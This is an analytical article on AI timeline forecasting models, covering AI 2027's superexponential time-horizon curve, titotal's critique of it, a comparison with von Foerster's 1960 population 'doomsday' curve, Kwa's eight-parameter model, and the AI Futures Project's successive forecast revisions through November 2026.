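In the post, as overfeed.news reports it, Pachocki also expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five to six months at the new slope and roughly three years at the old one.

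## Timeline models with many parameters

A trend line for loss or time horizons gives a date for AI that can replace human researchers only if forecasters also decide what level of the trend would be enough and whether the trend will bend before it gets there. Timeline models turn these judgements into parameters. The forecaster gives each parameter a range of plausible values, and each run of the simulation draws one value from every range.

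In a timeline model, the forecaster sets most of the parameters by judgement instead of fitting them to data, so the spread of forecast dates depends mainly on how wide a range the forecaster chose for each parameter.

### The time-horizon method in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. They later added a note that they had thought 2027 the most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a timeline model to support the story. It forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

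The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon:

- It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 months.
- Each forecaster names the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose 10 years.
- About 40% of the simulations use an exponential. Another 40% or so use a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
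- The program adds a few months for the AI to become cheap, then shortens the forecast because better AI should speed up AI research.

On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings it includes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, in about January 2029. For any starting doubling time T and reduction α, the horizon becomes infinite T/α after the start. The table compares this curve with an exponential that keeps the 4.5-month doubling time, with a year taken as 2,000 working hours.

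| 80% time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, superexponential | Months, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 37 | 73 |
| 134,000 years of work | 30 | 43 | 135 |
| Infinite | – | 45 | never |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but reaching it takes only about eight months longer on the superexponential curve, compared with more than two years on the exponential.

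### A population curve with a date for infinity

Forecasters had used a curve of this type before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted one to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species, but that people can cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their formula is

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

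The formula has three free parameters because the date to which it counts the years left was also fitted. The best-fitting date was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

The superexponential curve in AI 2027 has the same functional form:

horizon = 15 minutes × (45 / months left)^6.58

Only the exponent differs. Each doubling uses up half of the time left when the exponent is close to 1, and 10% when it is 6.58.

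The population formula had eight data points for each free parameter, more than most curves in AI forecasting. Von Foerster and colleagues also described a kind of hindcast. They wrote that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these imaginary forecasts against their own fitted date, not against an observed event.

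Later population counts provide a real test. The table gives the formula's value for the years in which world population passed each round number.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 45 | 8 |

A little over 8 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. But the formula requires a growth rate that rises without limit, and the actual rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen to about half that. Anyone who checked only the total would have seen the forecast appear to hold for 26 years after its main assumption had failed.

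Von Foerster and colleagues defended the extrapolation as a short one, only 4% beyond their last data point. The 4% is in calendar time (69 years is about 4% of 1,958), and over those 69 years the extrapolated population rose from under 3 billion to infinity.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027 (2025), wrote about von Foerster's curve in an essay that SSC Podcast (2019) released as audio.

### titotal's critique

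In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and objected that the date when the curve reaches infinity, T/α, does not depend on the starting horizon. If AI could do only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025, 60 billion times shorter than the real figure, the superexponential curve would still reach 1.5 months of work 15 months later. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with that change and still got a most likely date in the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035.

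The curve's forecast therefore depends mostly on the doubling time and the 10% reduction, and only a little on METR's measurement of what AI can do now. The first version gave no range for the 10%, and Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain why they chose it.

titotal also found that the model matched the past poorly. Its allowance for AI speeding up research applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" one bent upwards. Run backwards, the same allowance implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3% to 30%. With the allowance included, the typical superexponential curve missed the horizons METR had measured for earlier models, and the exponential fitted them only loosely.

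The curve on the AI 2027 website fitted the data much better, but the model had not produced it. The curve was drawn with each doubling 15% easier than the last instead of 10%, and the chart left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kokotajlo's team told titotal that the time horizons of those two models were too short to be meaningful, though they dropped GPT-3 at 2 seconds and kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds. Lifland later compared the chart with actual runs of the simulation and agreed that it did not represent them.

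Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which starts by forecasting when AI will match the best people on the RE-Bench research problems. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores and guessed its ceiling, because the data could not determine it. When titotal fitted the ceiling too, the curve had already nearly levelled off. The code used a date range that each forecaster entered by hand, not the date from the fit. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the sigmoid gave early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland replied that the fit had informed the estimates.

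titotal fitted two curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 data points to show how little the data constrain forecasts. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six forecasts, each of which fits the data if one accepts a plausible argument for ignoring some of the points.

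| Story | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Slow, steady acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run line | 2031 | 2035 |
| Sigmoid that levels off | never | never |

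titotal endorsed none of the six. Later data have ruled out the two fastest. METR's update of November 2026 put the strongest models' 50% horizon at about a working week, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than that.

The superexponential curve did better without the allowance for faster research. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, it gives about 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 27 and 70 minutes, although it had changed its tasks in between. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 49 and 71 minutes, so we can't tell from these two AI models whether doubling times are getting shorter.

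### The case for superexponential growth and for imperfect models

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication, accepted some of the criticisms and disagreed with others. An updated model, released in June 2025, used a range for the 10% reduction and moved Lifland's dates about two years later. Lifland also agreed to withdraw one argument for superexponential growth. Companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, and the original write-up treated this as a sign of acceleration. titotal pointed out that the shorter delay makes growth look faster than it is.

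*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the group's next model, keeps the main theoretical argument. The argument is that some AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, and a curve can reach infinity on a finite date only by growing faster than an exponential. Population, by contrast, could never have become infinite.

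The argument depends on how one defines the horizon. METR bases it on an AI's own success rate, not its advantage over people. As long as that rate keeps falling towards zero on longer tasks, the horizon stays finite, even for an AI that beats everyone. The AI 2027 write-up conceded this. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't determine when the acceleration begins or whether each doubling should take 10% or 1% less time than the last.

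Lifland and Jurkovic's other reason does bear on the size of the reduction. They guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because a year-long project needs few skills that a week-long one doesn't. Each step is five or six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess agrees with a 10% reduction per doubling. titotal doubted the guess, because AI models learn from examples, and short tasks have far more tutorials and worked solutions. Neither side had measurements for the long tasks.

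Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential curve for theoretical reasons, but he did not count the fast growth since 2024 as evidence for it. In December 2025 he thought the growth more likely came from a burst of reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where there is no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth.

The group argues that uncertain models are worth publishing because people will plan for the future anyway. Expert forecasts offer little to rely on, since the median date in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. A written model lets readers see which assumption they disagree with and change it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjust the model's output before calling it a forecast. In 2025 the model's date for a superhuman coder was December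 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030.

titotal did not object to rough models as an exercise, only to presenting them as rigorous research when people were making life decisions on the strength of them. That is fair criticism of how the AI 2027 forecast reached the public. But titotal could check the forecast only because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their code. Their group later found a bug in the same part of the model where titotal had noticed the 66% discrepancy.

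### Thirty-three parameters and eight

The AI Futures Project released its next model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Researchers raise that efficiency by writing code and running experiments. AI speeds them up, first by automating coding and later by automating what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The model estimates how much effective compute reaching this milestone would take by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a threshold that the forecaster chooses.

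Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters. One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", corresponds to the 10% reduction in the older model. Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Measurements can hardly narrow that range, because Moss's straight-line and curved trends fitted METR's data almost equally well. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential moved the date from 2029 to 2034. An exponential with the faster recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

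Kwa wrote a smaller model in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Its three equations are

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

R is the rate of research, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and S is software efficiency. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute, respectively, speed up research. A higher β means software gets harder to improve as it gets better, and a higher v means automation advances faster.

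The first equation contains the feedback. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. This makes research 100^α times as fast. In Kwa's ranges, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so research is 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

The forecast depends on a judgement about the parameter v. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), which is about 1,000 at the low end and 240 million at the high end. At Kwa's starting rates, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, that would take 2.7 and 7.5 years respectively. The full simulation also includes the feedback and a slowdown in compute growth after 2029.

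Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Three of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious: it has no superexponential trend, AI never automates the last fraction of the work, and extra output on automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the others. After experimenting with this model and the larger one, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

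That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models with the same inputs tend to give similar dates, and Kwa took the parameter values from other timeline models and from asking people. Kwa describes the values as "basically educated guesses" and says that a backtest (or hindcast) is probably not feasible. The model's main effect is AI speeding up AI research, and there was hardly any such speedup to measure before 2025.

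Reducing 33 parameters to eight therefore leaves the forecast no better tested, but it makes the forecast easier to criticise, because readers can see that β and v affect the date most and argue about those two.

### How the dates moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo have published several revisions. The table gives their overall median dates, after their adjustments to the model. The 2025 forecast in the first row is for the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.

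| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | New model, with less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Evidence of faster progress |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods that use coding speedups and revenue |

The December revision came mostly from changes to the model. With Lifland's middle values, the superexponential version of the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speedup from early AI. The old model was unintentionally built on the assumption that software never gets harder to improve, and it overestimated how much AI would help before the milestone, partly because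 of the bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of compute used for experiments, and revised parameter values each added one year. New time-horizon data accounted for only 0.6 years.

A simulation's range of dates covers uncertainty about the parameters but not about the equations. Here, changing the equations moved the date by several years within eight months, and new evidence contributed little to the shift.

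The spring revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), responded to evidence when it moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. One reason was the group's own scoring of the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the arrival of the Automated Coder in 2028. The update also cites AI companies' growing revenue, and company researchers who had repeated their predictions of early automation.

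This scoring is an out-of-sample test, because the group wrote the predictions down before the events. But the estimated pace depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. The pace is also a parameter that the group estimates after the fact, and a scenario that may run at any speed is harder to refute than one with fixed dates.

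### Coding speedups in place of time horizons

By August 2026 the group had lost confidence in time horizons as the main input. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

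Their simplest version has three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

The calculation is easy to follow, but its inputs are uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the resulting doubling time because the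 newest model in the survey was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to other researchers.

The group also fitted a curve relating AI companies' revenue to capability. Kokotajlo got similar dates from the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The methods are not fully independent, because all three feed into the same model of how research speeds up, and the same person chose the parameters for each. According to a note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output beforehand.

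Their middle 80% ranges for the Automated Coder also differed greatly. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

### The revision of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later the group shortened its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. At this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

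Lifland and colleagues' largest input was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration it found there, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7x speedup from AI alone. Other researchers can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

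The AI Futures Model had not expected this. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues combined several methods to produce new dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
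| Capability index and research speedup | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Trend in staff reports of their own speedup | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from filtering the simulations, a standard way to update on new data that works well when the model is roughly right. But the model gave the observation a probability under 4%, which is also a reason to doubt the model. The filter keeps only the runs with unusual parameter values and extends them with the same equations. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast became slower. They list possible reasons why the model was wrong and say they could not reach strong conclusions.

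The other methods don't have that problem, but most of them extend a recent trend from one company. Three of the five rows also rely at least partly on Anthropic's reports about its own work.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later changed position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is about automating AI research and provides no evidence about what comes after. People who expect slow progress usually think data from other fields will be the bottleneck, which METR's evidence does not address. This objection applies to the forecast of AI that beats experts at everything, but not to that of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

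Tadepalli also disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of it, but did not rule out compute for experiments as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no help from AI.

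Estimates of the speedup from AI also depend on the question asked. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli used a speedup of 7 in an explainer and found that it was enough to explain most of the acceleration. But on the same assumptions, a sevenfold speedup means that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 and overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

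The two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers were choosing between its newest models and GPT-5.2, not between AI and no AI, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher than the survey implies. Asking Anthropic's staff what they would give up to keep AI at all would directly check the sevenfold estimate and the input that moved the November forecast most.
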